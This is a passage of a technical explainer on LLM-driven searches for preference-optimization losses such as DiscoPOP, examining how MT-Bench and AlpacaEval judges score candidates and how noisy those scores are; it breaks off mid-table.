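# Using language-model judges to select automatically discovered preference-optimization losses

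## What is a preference-objective search, and what does a language-model judge do in it?

Preference optimization is a stage of language-model training in which a model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, to make the better answer more likely. The loss is the mathematical function that turns each comparison into a training signal, and until recently researchers derived such losses by hand. A preference-objective search automates that work. A program proposes a loss, trains a model with it, measures the trained model's performance, and uses the result to choose what to try next. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran such a search and measured performance with a judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers.

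Whether such a grade can identify a better loss depends on what the loss does, where the process uses the grade, and how the judge produces it.

### From preference pairs to a loss

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The older way of using these pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two steps. The first step trains a reward model to score answers, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The second step trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. A constant, β, sets the weight of the penalty.

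In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that training can skip the reward model. The penalised problem has a known solution: the best model gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), up to a normalising constant. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between the rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer, the prompt term cancels. What remains is βρ, where

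ρ = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model, respectively, assign to an answer. This log-ratio difference measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. It is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

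In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected answer starts out more likely. After some training, the log probabilities are −36 and −44. The chosen answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, so ρ = 4 − (−6) = 10. With β = 0.05, the value Lu and colleagues used throughout their search, βρ = 0.5.

A loss still has to say what to do with that number. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that guessing which of two answers a rater preferred is a binary classification problem, and that statisticians have a large stock of losses for such problems. Put any suitable scalar function f around βρ, average f(βρ) over the pairs, and the result is a preference-optimization loss. Three methods that researchers had derived separately turn out to be three choices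 of f:

- DPO (direct preference optimization) uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βρ)).
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ).
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the squared loss, (βρ − 1)².

For the pair above, exp(−0.5) is 0.607, so the DPO loss is log(1.607) = 0.474. The hinge loss is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The values themselves matter less than the slopes, because the slope determines how hard the optimizer pushes on this pair:

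| βρ | DPO: loss (slope) | Hinge: loss (slope) | Squared: loss (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 (−0.50) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−2) |
| 0.5 | 0.474 (−0.38) | 0.5 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) |
| 2 | 0.127 (−0.12) | 0 (0) | 1 (+2) |

Where f has a negative slope, training raises ρ further. The logistic loss has a negative slope however large the margin gets. The hinge loss has a constant negative slope until βρ reaches 1, after which the pair no longer affects training. The squared loss has a positive slope once βρ passes 1, so training lowers ρ again. Tang and colleagues find that the tail of f determines how strongly a loss holds the model to its reference, so the same β keeps the model closer to its reference under some losses than under others. Their one general requirement is that f have a negative slope at zero, since otherwise the first training step would push the model towards the rejected answers.

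Some of these names refer to more than one loss. The original SLiC loss had no reference model and included a supervised term. The hinge loss above is a later version that divides by the reference probabilities, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits to Liu and colleagues. IPO also has more than one scaling. The code that Lu and colleagues gave their search as a starting example uses (ρ − 1/(2β))², which is smallest at βρ = 0.5 instead of 1. With β at 0.05, the target is ρ = 10, so the invented pair would already have zero loss.

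Tang and colleagues also list classification losses that nobody had yet turned into a preference method, including the exponential loss, exp(−βρ), which the older AdaBoost algorithm uses. Such gaps make an automated search attractive, because there are endless candidates for f and many differ by only a few lines of code.

### Two loops, and the judge's place in them

A search for f consists of one optimization inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training, which holds f fixed and adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of f(βρ) over the preference pairs. The outer loop runs this training for each candidate f, gives the trained model a score, called the selection signal, and looks for the f whose model scores highest.

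In the system that Lu and colleagues built, a language model (GPT-4) also does the proposing. Its instructions cast it as a machine learning researcher testing loss functions and ask for three things each time: a line of reasoning, a name, and Python code. It starts from a handful of established losses, each with the score its model obtained. From there every round runs the same way:

1. GPT-4 writes a new loss.
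2. The program runs unit tests on the code and, if they fail, sends back the error message and asks for another attempt.
3. The inner loop trains a model with the new loss, keeping all other settings unchanged.
4. The judge scores the trained model's answers.
5. The score goes back to GPT-4 as a single "fitness" figure with a request for the next candidate.

Sakana AI, which ran the project with Oxford and Cambridge, describes GPT-4's role as that of an evolutionary mutation operator that works on code. The candidate losses need not have the form f(βρ). Each receives four separate log probabilities, for the chosen and rejected responses under the trained and reference models, and can combine them in any way.

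The judge's score never enters the gradient. For one pair the gradient of the loss is

β · f′(βρ) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

and every quantity in it comes from the pair, the two models and f. The judge only sees answers from a model whose weights have stopped changing. Training against a reward model works quite differently, because there each score on each sampled answer pushes the weights directly. In a search the judge contributes one number per finished model, or about a hundred numbers over the roughly hundred losses that Lu and colleagues tried. Those numbers decide which loss survives, and, because they also sit in GPT-4's prompt, they influence which losses it proposes next. If the judge overrates some trait, the search has no way to teach that trait outright. It can only favour losses that happen to bring out more of the trait from the same preference pairs.

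A search needs an outside score of this kind because values from different loss functions can't be compared directly. The invented pair has a loss of 0.474 under DPO and 0.5 under the hinge loss, but the two functions use different scales. The share of unseen preference pairs with positive ρ can be compared across losses, but Lu and colleagues found that statistics of this sort did not correlate strongly with the judge's scores. The loss they recommended had the lowest accuracy of the four they plotted. This may reflect a flaw in pair accuracy or a problem with the judge, and the training curves alone are not enough to tell which.

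The outer loop works with any score. Lu and colleagues first searched for losses for a small image classifier, using validation accuracy as the score. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so they used MT-Bench there.

### How MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 produce a number

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote the 80 MT-Bench questions by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns, and the model being tested answers both. For example, it writes a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, grades each answer separately.

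The grading prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. For the second turn, the judge reads the whole conversation but grades only the last answer. A variant of the prompt adds a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues introduced this variant after a test in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 cases without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

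The benchmark score is the average of the 160 grades, so one extra point on one answer raises it by 1/160, or 0.00625. Lu and colleagues began their search by telling GPT-4 that DPO had scored 7.8875 and the hinge loss 7.88125, a difference equal to one point on one answer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 single-turn instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than grading each answer on its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers to each instruction and outputs a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, times 100. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on three instructions would give a win rate of 40%. A model identical to the baseline scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win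 rate of 40% into 60%. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict, a problem that single grading avoids. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. AlpacaEval randomises the order for this reason. Zheng and colleagues noted when they introduced single grading that its absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge changes, and that it may miss subtle differences between two particular models. The second weakness matters in a loss search, where the judge has to tell very similar models apart.

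### Why a search would trust them

Much of the appeal of language-model judges is their speed and low price. The inner loop in Lu and colleagues' search took about half an hour per candidate on eight GPUs, and a panel of human raters could not keep up with that. Dubois and colleagues say that live human voting costs too much to guide model development. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) put the price of 1,000 judgements at between $0.25 and $4.16, depending on the judge, in *JudgeArena*, an open-source package that runs the main judge benchmarks under one interface. Those prices imply a cost of between $0.20 and $3.40 for one pass through AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

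To test whether language-model judges agree with people, the MT-Bench study collected around 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Later work usually repeats these figures. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 66% when it compared answers and 60% when it graded them singly. Human raters then agreed with each other 63% of the time, and random voting would give 33%.

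The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, a base model with no conversational training, to GPT-4 itself, and their MT-Bench scores ranged from 2.6 to 9.0. Agreement was close to 100% for pairs of models far apart in quality and about 70% for the closest pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. A search produces almost only close pairs, because its candidates start from the same model and are trained on the same data with the same settings, under slightly different losses. The 70% figure is therefore more relevant to a search, though agreement there may be even lower.

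Dubois and colleagues validated AlpacaEval in a similar way, by comparing its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.94, rising to 0.98 with length control. They treat the Arena as a "silver standard" because its users may reward surface features over factual accuracy. Win rates on their leaderboard ranged from about 2% to the baseline's 50%, and getting the broad order of such a list right is much easier than ordering a dozen variants of one model.

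### Where the benchmarks and their judges stand now

Papers on preference optimization still report these scores, and a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard, has mostly been added to the older two rather than replacing them. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) evaluates on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and calls all three widely adopted. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026), which presents a variant of DPO, cites the same three. Arena-Hard works like AlpacaEval, with a judge comparing each answer against a baseline's, but draws its 500 prompts from difficult user requests on Chatbot Arena. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes Arena-Hard as meant to separate strong models from one another. A second version of Arena-Hard adds 250 creative-writing prompts, and *Examining Reasoning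 LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports results on that version both with and without a statistical correction for style.

The judges have changed, though, and this has changed the scores. The 2025 paper on online sampling replaced the official MT-Bench judge with GPT-4o, so its scores cannot be compared with those from 2023 or 2024. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is now retiring GPT-4o too, which makes many published evaluations impossible to repeat. The choice of baseline also matters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 models as baselines and favoured middling ones.

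On open-ended questions, the measured agreement between language-model judges and people is much lower for the judges of 2026 than it was for GPT-4 in 2023. Lushtaku and colleagues ran ten judge set-ups, with models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5, on English questions from LMArena (the present name of Chatbot Arena) and compared the verdicts with users' votes. The judges scored between 0.08 and 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The 2023 figures, with ties included, correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 (computed from the published percentages, with chance at one in three).

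The models compared were the 20 with the most votes, which Lushtaku and colleagues describe as much stronger and closer together than those in earlier validations, so the results don't show that judges have got worse. People do little better. When the researchers re-annotated 200 questions themselves, their kappa with the original votes was 0.2. Their text says that the judges beat this, but their table shows none above 0.17, and the 200 questions included French ones. Aggregating over many questions recovers some of the signal. The judges' rankings of the 20 models correlated with the human ranking at between 0.48 and 0.78, but the margins of error were very wide. For the best judge, the 95% interval ran from 0.47 to 0.92.

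Judges agree with humans far more often when the question is concrete. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge decided whether a response broke a specific rule in a rubric. It matched human annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the humans matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In MT-Bench, the judge gives a general rating out of ten, which is much closer to LMArena voting than to checking a specific rule.

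Some recent studies report that a judge agrees with people better than people agree with each other, but these comparisons can favor the judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while pairs of humans agreed only 56% of the time. A majority vote averages out the quirks of individual raters, so it is easier to match than any one of them, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) cautions about a similar result of its own. In *EuroExec* (2026), the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which made its correlation with human scores look stronger than it was. Stretching the scale this way would not by itself change which loss wins a search, since the order stays the same, but it would make the winner's lead look larger than people would find it.

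Using several judges helps less than one would hope. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model answers, had eight judges predict which of two answers people preferred, or whether the two tied. The majority vote was right only 48 to 50% of the time. Five of the judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with one another more than with the other three, so their votes were not independent. A single small Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on human preferences for the task, was more accurate than the panel.

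## What did the search scored on MT-Bench find?

Lu and colleagues tried about 100 losses and listed seven that scored above DPO on MT-Bench. They recommended one, which they named DiscoPOP (discovered preference optimization), although it ranked only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. The top-scoring loss, DBAQL, later did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### The fixed part of each experiment

Only the loss changed between runs. Each run started from the same copy of Gemma 7B, an open Google model, which had already been trained to imitate good answers from about 10,000 conversations. The run then made two passes over DPO Mix 7K, about 7,000 preference pairs that the company Argilla assembled by keeping pairs with highly rated chosen answers. Each weight update used 128 pairs, so a full run made only about 110 updates (computed from the published settings).

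The recipe came from the alignment handbook, a public code collection. With DPO as its loss, it produces Zephyr 7B Gemma, which on release had the best MT-Bench score of any model its size. The search therefore had to beat a baseline that was already strong on the benchmark the search used.

A hundred runs, each taking half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, require about 400 GPU-hours and 16,000 grades from the judge (again calculated), which is a small amount by the standards of language-model research.

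### How GPT-4 read the scores

Lu and colleagues published a log of one run, with GPT-4's stated reasoning before each proposal. GPT-4 had the earlier scores in its prompt, including 7.8875 for DPO, 7.88125 for the hinge loss and 7.84 for the squared loss. It often misjudged how a new score compared with them:

| Candidate | MT-Bench score | GPT-4's comment on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss with a margin | 7.709 | Better than the hinge and squared losses |
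| Logistic plus hinge loss | 7.738 | Slightly better than DPO |
| Focal logistic loss | 7.841 | A moderate effect, with some merit |
| Logistic loss with temperature 2 | 7.869 | A positive impact |
| Logistic loss with decaying weights | 7.872 | A slight increase |
| PADLL | 7.941 | A slight improvement |

The comments on the margin loss and the logistic-plus-hinge loss are false. The next three are true only if each loss is compared with the candidate immediately before it, since all three scored below DPO. Of the first 14 losses scored in this log, only PADLL beat DPO. Four other candidates failed the unit tests, three of them because their code returned a single average instead of one value per pair.

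Some of GPT-4's descriptions of its code were also wrong. Its "temperature" divides ρ by 2, which is the same as running DPO with β at 0.025 instead of 0.05. Its "decaying weights" were supposed to favour recent samples, but the code assigns weights by position within a batch. With two pairs on each GPU, this is DPO with the weight of one arbitrary pair in every two reduced by 10%. GPT-4 treated the score of 7.872 as evidence that favouring recent samples helps, and based PADLL on that idea.

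The margin loss is more useful for judging the scores themselves. It subtracts 0.1 from ρ, which shifts βρ by 0.005 and changes the initial gradient on each pair by about 0.25 per cent. But it scored 0.18 below DPO, twice the lead of the best discovered loss.

The lowest score in this part of the log, 6.425, belongs to a loss with label smoothing, a technique that allows for a small share of wrong labels. The code simplifies to

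0.45 · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + 0.55 · log(1 + exp(βρ))

The second term, which favours a lower ρ, has the larger weight. At the start of training the loss has a slope of +0.05, compared with −0.50 for DPO, and it is smallest at about ρ = −4. Training therefore pulls the model slightly towards the rejected answers, which may well explain why it scored almost 1.5 points below DPO. Label smoothing normally keeps most of the weight on the first term, so the fault was in GPT-4's code. GPT-4 instead concluded that label smoothing might not suit the task and moved on.

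None of this affected the final ranking, which used the scores themselves and not GPT-4's comments on them. But it wasted candidates and led GPT-4 to keep or drop ideas for bad reasons. There is evidence that a proposer can use feedback when the score is informative. When Lu and colleagues withheld the accuracy figures from GPT-4 in one version of the smaller search for image-classification losses, its proposals got worse and stopped improving on one another. They didn't report the same test for the language-model search.

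### The seven losses

In the table below, L is DPO's logistic loss, E is the exponential loss and H is the hinge loss. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) is another human-designed loss, used here in a version for pairs.

| Loss | Form | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | L and E, weighted by the variance of ρ | 7.978 |
| AQL | L and H, weighted by ρ | 7.953 |
| PADLL | 0.9 L, halved where ρ is negative | 7.941 |
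| AQFL | L and H, weighted by the distance of ρ from a batch statistic | 7.931 |
| CELL | Half L, half E | 7.925 |
| DiscoPOP (originally LRML) | L where ρ is negative, E where it is positive, with a smooth switch | 7.916 |
| PFL | L/2 or 2H, depending on which answer the model finds likelier | 7.900 |
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | L | 7.888 |
| Hinge | H | 7.881 |
| DPO, official Zephyr 7B Gemma | L | 7.810 |
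| KTO | Separate terms for the chosen and rejected answers | 7.603 |

DBAQL's lead of 0.09 over DPO amounts to about 14 grade points across 160 answers, and DiscoPOP's lead of 0.03 to four or five. Two models trained with the same DPO loss differ by 0.08, which suggests caution about gaps of this size. Jakob Foerster, a senior author of the search, later co-wrote *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), which calls such comparisons on language models costly and noisy and uses simulated control tasks instead.

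Sakana AI remarks that GPT-4's names for its losses summarise the ideas "in a surprisingly accurate manner". For "combined exponential + logistic loss" (CELL) this is true. DBAQL, however, is short for "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", and it uses no quantile. The code assigns a value to a variable called `moving_quantile` and never refers to it again. With that line removed, the loss is

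w · log(1 + exp(−βρ/0.9)) + (1 − w) · exp(−0.9βρ), where w = σ(variance of ρ in the batch)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. At the start of training every ρ is zero, so the variance is zero and w is 0.5. As training separates the pairs, w rises quickly. A standard deviation of 3 in ρ gives a variance of 9 and a w of 0.9999. The exponential term then has almost no weight, and the loss is nearly DPO with β at 0.056 instead of 0.05. The search's top result is therefore close to the baseline for much of training if the values of ρ spread out by a few units.

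AQL ("adaptive quantile loss") does use its moving quantile, but the quantile barely moves. The code computes it from scratch for each batch as 0.5 plus a hundredth of a quantity between −0.5 and 0.5, so it always lies between 0.495 and 0.505. In effect, AQL is a fixed blend of the logistic and hinge losses that gives more weight to the hinge loss as ρ grows.

PFL ("policy focused loss") leaves out β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, or 20 times the value used everywhere else. This should change how closely the model stays to its reference, and PFL did have the lowest win rate of all the losses on AlpacaEval 2.0. On MT-Bench, however, it scored 7.900, slightly above DPO.

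### What DiscoPOP does to a preference pair

DiscoPOP's formula is

f(βρ) = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05

The sigmoid sets the weight of each of the two losses. During the search β was also 0.05, so βρ/τ was equal to ρ. Each loss has a weight of one half when ρ is zero. The exponential loss has 95% of the weight at ρ = 3, and the logistic loss has 95% at ρ = −3. GPT-4's code applied the sigmoid directly to ρ, so the loss would have changed shape with every change of β. Lu and colleagues added τ afterwards to prevent this.

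These values show the effect on a single pair at β = 0.05. The slopes are with respect to βρ, and a negative slope means that training raises ρ (all values computed from the formula):

| ρ | Weight on exponential | DiscoPOP: loss (slope) | DPO: loss (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.974 (−0.62) | 0.974 (−0.62) |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.786 (0) | 0.754 (−0.53) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.847 (+0.78) | 0.693 (−0.50) |
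| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.878 (0) | 0.658 (−0.48) |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.607 (−0.61) | 0.474 (−0.38) |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.135 (−0.14) | 0.127 (−0.12) |

The blend makes sense when ρ is far from zero. On pairs where ρ is strongly negative, a pure exponential loss would push increasingly hard as ρ falls, so a few mislabelled pairs could dominate training. The logistic loss limits that push. On pairs where ρ is positive, the exponential loss pushes harder than DPO, about 1.6 times as hard at ρ = 10, and the difference fades as ρ grows.

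The loss has a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44, so it is non-convex, unlike the DPO loss, which decreases everywhere. The paper labels these positions as values of βρ, but its formula gives the loss values it reports there only if they are values of ρ.

Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, between the dip and the hump, where DiscoPOP's slope is positive. The first update therefore pushes the model towards the rejected answers, and harder than DPO pushes it towards the chosen ones. This violates Tang and colleagues' one general requirement. Lu and colleagues call the gradient at this point negative, which conflicts with where they place the dip and the hump. They suggest that the odd shape may act as a kind of curriculum or add useful randomness, but don't test either idea. The shape may also explain DiscoPOP's low accuracy on unseen preference pairs, since it can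 leave some pairs in the dip, with ρ below zero.

They examined another possible benefit of the dip, that it catches pairs with unreliable labels. They trained a small model to write positive film reviews and found 1.35% of its training pairs between the dip and the hump. The two answers in those pairs differed in sentiment score by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 across the whole set, so their labels were harder to get right. But the averages for the separate regions only combine to give 3.86 if the figures for below the dip and above the hump are swapped. After that correction, pairs below the dip differ by 1.14 on average. This weakens the argument, because answers with similar scores would then be common among all pairs with a low ρ, and a loss without a dip might well show the same pattern.

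The formula also helps explain where DiscoPOP fails. In the film-review experiment, it did not converge properly when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. Because τ stays at 0.05, the dip and the hump stay at fixed values of βρ, so their positions in ρ change with β. At β = 0.01, the hump is at ρ = 7.2, and a pair has to move against the slope to get past it. The model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it settled in the dip. At β = 2.5, the dip and the hump are less than 0.1 apart in ρ, and the slope between them is 50 times as steep as at β = 0.05. Training there ended with a sharp spike in the loss, after which the model produced meaningless output. Lu and colleagues think that limiting the size of the gradient might prevent this, and note that the search used only β = 0.05.

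### Results on other tests

Sakana AI says that the team ran further tests to make sure it had not overfitted to MT-Bench. A test of this kind is a held-out evaluation, one that played no part in choosing the candidate. For AlpacaEval 2.0 they used two baselines, the usual GPT-4 Turbo and the starting model before preference training. The rows below follow the order of the MT-Bench scores, and every figure is a win rate in per cent, as Lu and colleagues report it:

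| Loss | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Same, length-controlled | Against starting model | Same, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 10.68 | 11.41 | 72.06 | 54.40 |
| AQL | 11.11 | 13.63 | 76.34 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | 14.07 | 14.89 | 81.10 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | 13.63 | 15.55 | 79.32 | 64.41 |
| CELL | 10.27 | 12.26 | 71.75 | 57.48 |
| DiscoPOP | 13.21 | 14.78 | 79.27 | 65.18 |
| PFL | 8.15 | 10.67 | 68.27 | 56.14 |
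| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 11.23 | 12.81 | 78.72 | 63.34 |
| Hinge | 10.67 | 13.16 | 75.05 | 59.67 |
| DPO, official | 11.99 | 14.73 | 75.75 | 59.88 |
| KTO | 12.57 | 13.58 | 78.81 | 62.76 |

PADLL, AQFL and DiscoPOP beat every human-designed loss in all four columns. DBAQL scores below DPO in all four and has the lowest length-controlled win rate against the starting model of any loss in the table. KTO, which had by far the lowest MT-Bench score, beats DBAQL in all four columns.

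How far DiscoPOP improves on DPO depends on which DPO model it is compared with. Against GPT-4 Turbo, with length control, DiscoPOP leads Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by 2 points and the official one by 0.05. The official model is a reasonable comparison because Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, the page accompanying the released model, states that its training was identical apart from the loss. Against the starting model, the official DPO model scores lower than Lu and colleagues' own, and DiscoPOP leads it by more than 5 points. The paper's standard errors are about 0.7 points against GPT-4 Turbo and 0.3 to 0.4 against the starting model, but they don't include variation between repeated training runs.

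For the second test, the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 8,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. A GPT-4 judge compared 694 of each model's summaries with ones that people had preferred. DPO won 88.3% of these comparisons and DiscoPOP 87.6%, or 82.8% and 81.9% with length control. Against the starting model, DPO had the higher raw win rate (54.4% to DiscoPOP's 53.5%), but DiscoPOP was ahead with length control (55.1% to 54.6%). Lu and colleagues describe DiscoPOP as slightly below the top performers on this task. However, the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a training tool that now includes DiscoPOP, lists TL;DR among the tasks on which DiscoPOP outperformed other losses. AQFL, one of the best losses on AlpacaEval, fell well behind DPO on the summaries.

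The film-review test is the most favourable to DiscoPOP and in some respects the best designed. GPT-2, a small and older language model, had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, given only their first few words. A sentiment classifier scored the results, rather than a language-model judge. Lu and colleagues trained each loss at nine values of β, so DPO could be judged at its best setting. They measured both the sentiment score and how far each model had moved from its reference, since a model can often gain reward simply by moving further.

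At β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP scored higher than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. At 0.05 and 0.1 it also scored slightly higher than the hinge loss, AQFL and PADLL. At 0.5 and 1, both DiscoPOP and DPO drifted further from the reference model and scored lower, with DiscoPOP generally still ahead. This is evidence that the loss can work well outside the setting in which the search found it. However, the task is narrow, and the published averages cover ten rounds of text generation from each trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

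### How DiscoPOP became the winner

DBAQL had the highest selection signal, but Lu and colleagues did not simply recommend the top scorer. They report that PADLL and LRML did consistently well on the held-out tasks, and they renamed LRML DiscoPOP "because of its unconventional properties and performance". Sakana AI's account also gives performance across several benchmarks as the reason.

Choosing this way was sensible, because a loss that does well on several tasks is a better one to recommend than a loss that does well only on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues are also open about the order of events. But they used AlpacaEval, TL;DR and IMDb to pick one loss from the seven, so those tests no longer gave an independent measure of it. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, because luck helps to put it on top (the winner's curse). An independent measure would need a new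 test, run after the choice.

The AlpacaEval results do allow a check on MT-Bench itself, because MT-Bench had already picked the seven losses. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks across the seven is 0.14 for length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo and 0.32 for raw ones. For length-controlled win rates against the starting model it is −0.25. (All three are computed from the published figures. A value of 1 would mean the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 no relation.)

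Seven losses are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation. It would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and removing PFL alone changes it from 0.14 to −0.37. All seven losses also came from the top of the same list, with MT-Bench scores between 7.900 and 7.978. MT-Bench might still separate good losses from bad ones across the full hundred, where the scores varied far more. But these figures don't show that MT-Bench can rank the leading candidates correctly, which a search needs to pick a single winner.

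The average of the seven losses is a rough test of the weaker claim that MT-Bench produced a good shortlist. All seven had beaten both DPO models on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, their mean win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is 11.6%, or 13.3% with length control, both between the two DPO models' figures. Against the starting model, their mean is 75.4%, slightly below both DPO models, or 60.4% with length control, again between the two. These means are computed from the published figures. Three of the shortlisted losses did well on AlpacaEval, but on average the shortlist was no better than DPO.

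## Can an MT-Bench score tell one loss from another?

MT-Bench can expose a loss that damages the model, such as the faulty label-smoothing loss that scored 6.4. But with one training run per loss, it can't reliably rank losses whose scores differ by less than about 0.2 points. All seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues listed scored within 0.1 points of DPO.

### Where the noise comes from

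Training a model with DPO a second time and rerunning MT-Bench would give a different score, because the training, the model's answers and the judge's grades all involve some randomness. Using a different set of questions would also change the score.

MT-Bench's 80 questions are a small sample of what people ask a chatbot, so the choice of questions matters. Suppose the difference between two models' grades varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average difference over 160 answers then has a standard error of 2/√160, or 0.16, which is nearly twice the largest lead over DPO in the search. Under the same assumption, detecting a true difference of 0.09 four times out of five would take about 3,900 grades. Category scores are even noisier because each is based on only 20 grades.

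The answers vary because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, a 2025 paper proposing another preference-optimization method, reports that the same model often gets different scores on the same MT-Bench question. It treats AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard as more reliable, and includes MT-Bench mainly because earlier papers did.

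*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates this variation from the judges' own by collecting three sets of answers from each system and having a panel of judges grade each set three times. The standard deviation between sets of answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings of the same set. If the two sources of variation are independent, those ratios imply that the judges account for only about 9 to 28% of the combined variance, so grading the same answers repeatedly would remove little of the noise.

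The judge still adds some variation at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges grade the same answers ten times at that setting. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on about 5% of comparisons in both AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, the higher-scoring of two models changed in 5.4% of comparisons. Most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark, and Gemini's list of the top models was the same in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while the two Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the repeat comparisons.

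Ayyagari's ten candidates ranged from a lightweight Gemini model to Claude Opus 4.5, so many comparisons were easy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of answers, deliberately close in quality, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's majority verdict on that pair, and on 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these reversals probably come from a preference for the answer shown first. When the same judges graded the answers one at a time, the average gap between the scores in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

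Training also adds variation, because the random seed affects things like the order in which the model sees the data. *CaveBench* (2026), a physical reasoning benchmark, reports two KTO runs of Qwen3.5-9B that used the same starting point and preference pairs and differed only in the seed. An answer counted only if the whole sequence was correct, so no judge was involved. The two models scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on questions with four events, a difference of 13 answers out of 200. Two models trained with SimPO, a loss that needs no reference model, both scored 57.2%. Two runs per loss are too few to tell whether KTO is less stable than SimPO, but they show that one loss can produce noticeably different models.

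### How large the noise was in the loss search

Lu and colleagues published one MT-Bench score per loss and no error bars. Their results do contain several models trained with almost the same loss, though, and the spread of those scores gives a rough idea of the noise:

| Model | How its loss differs from DPO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
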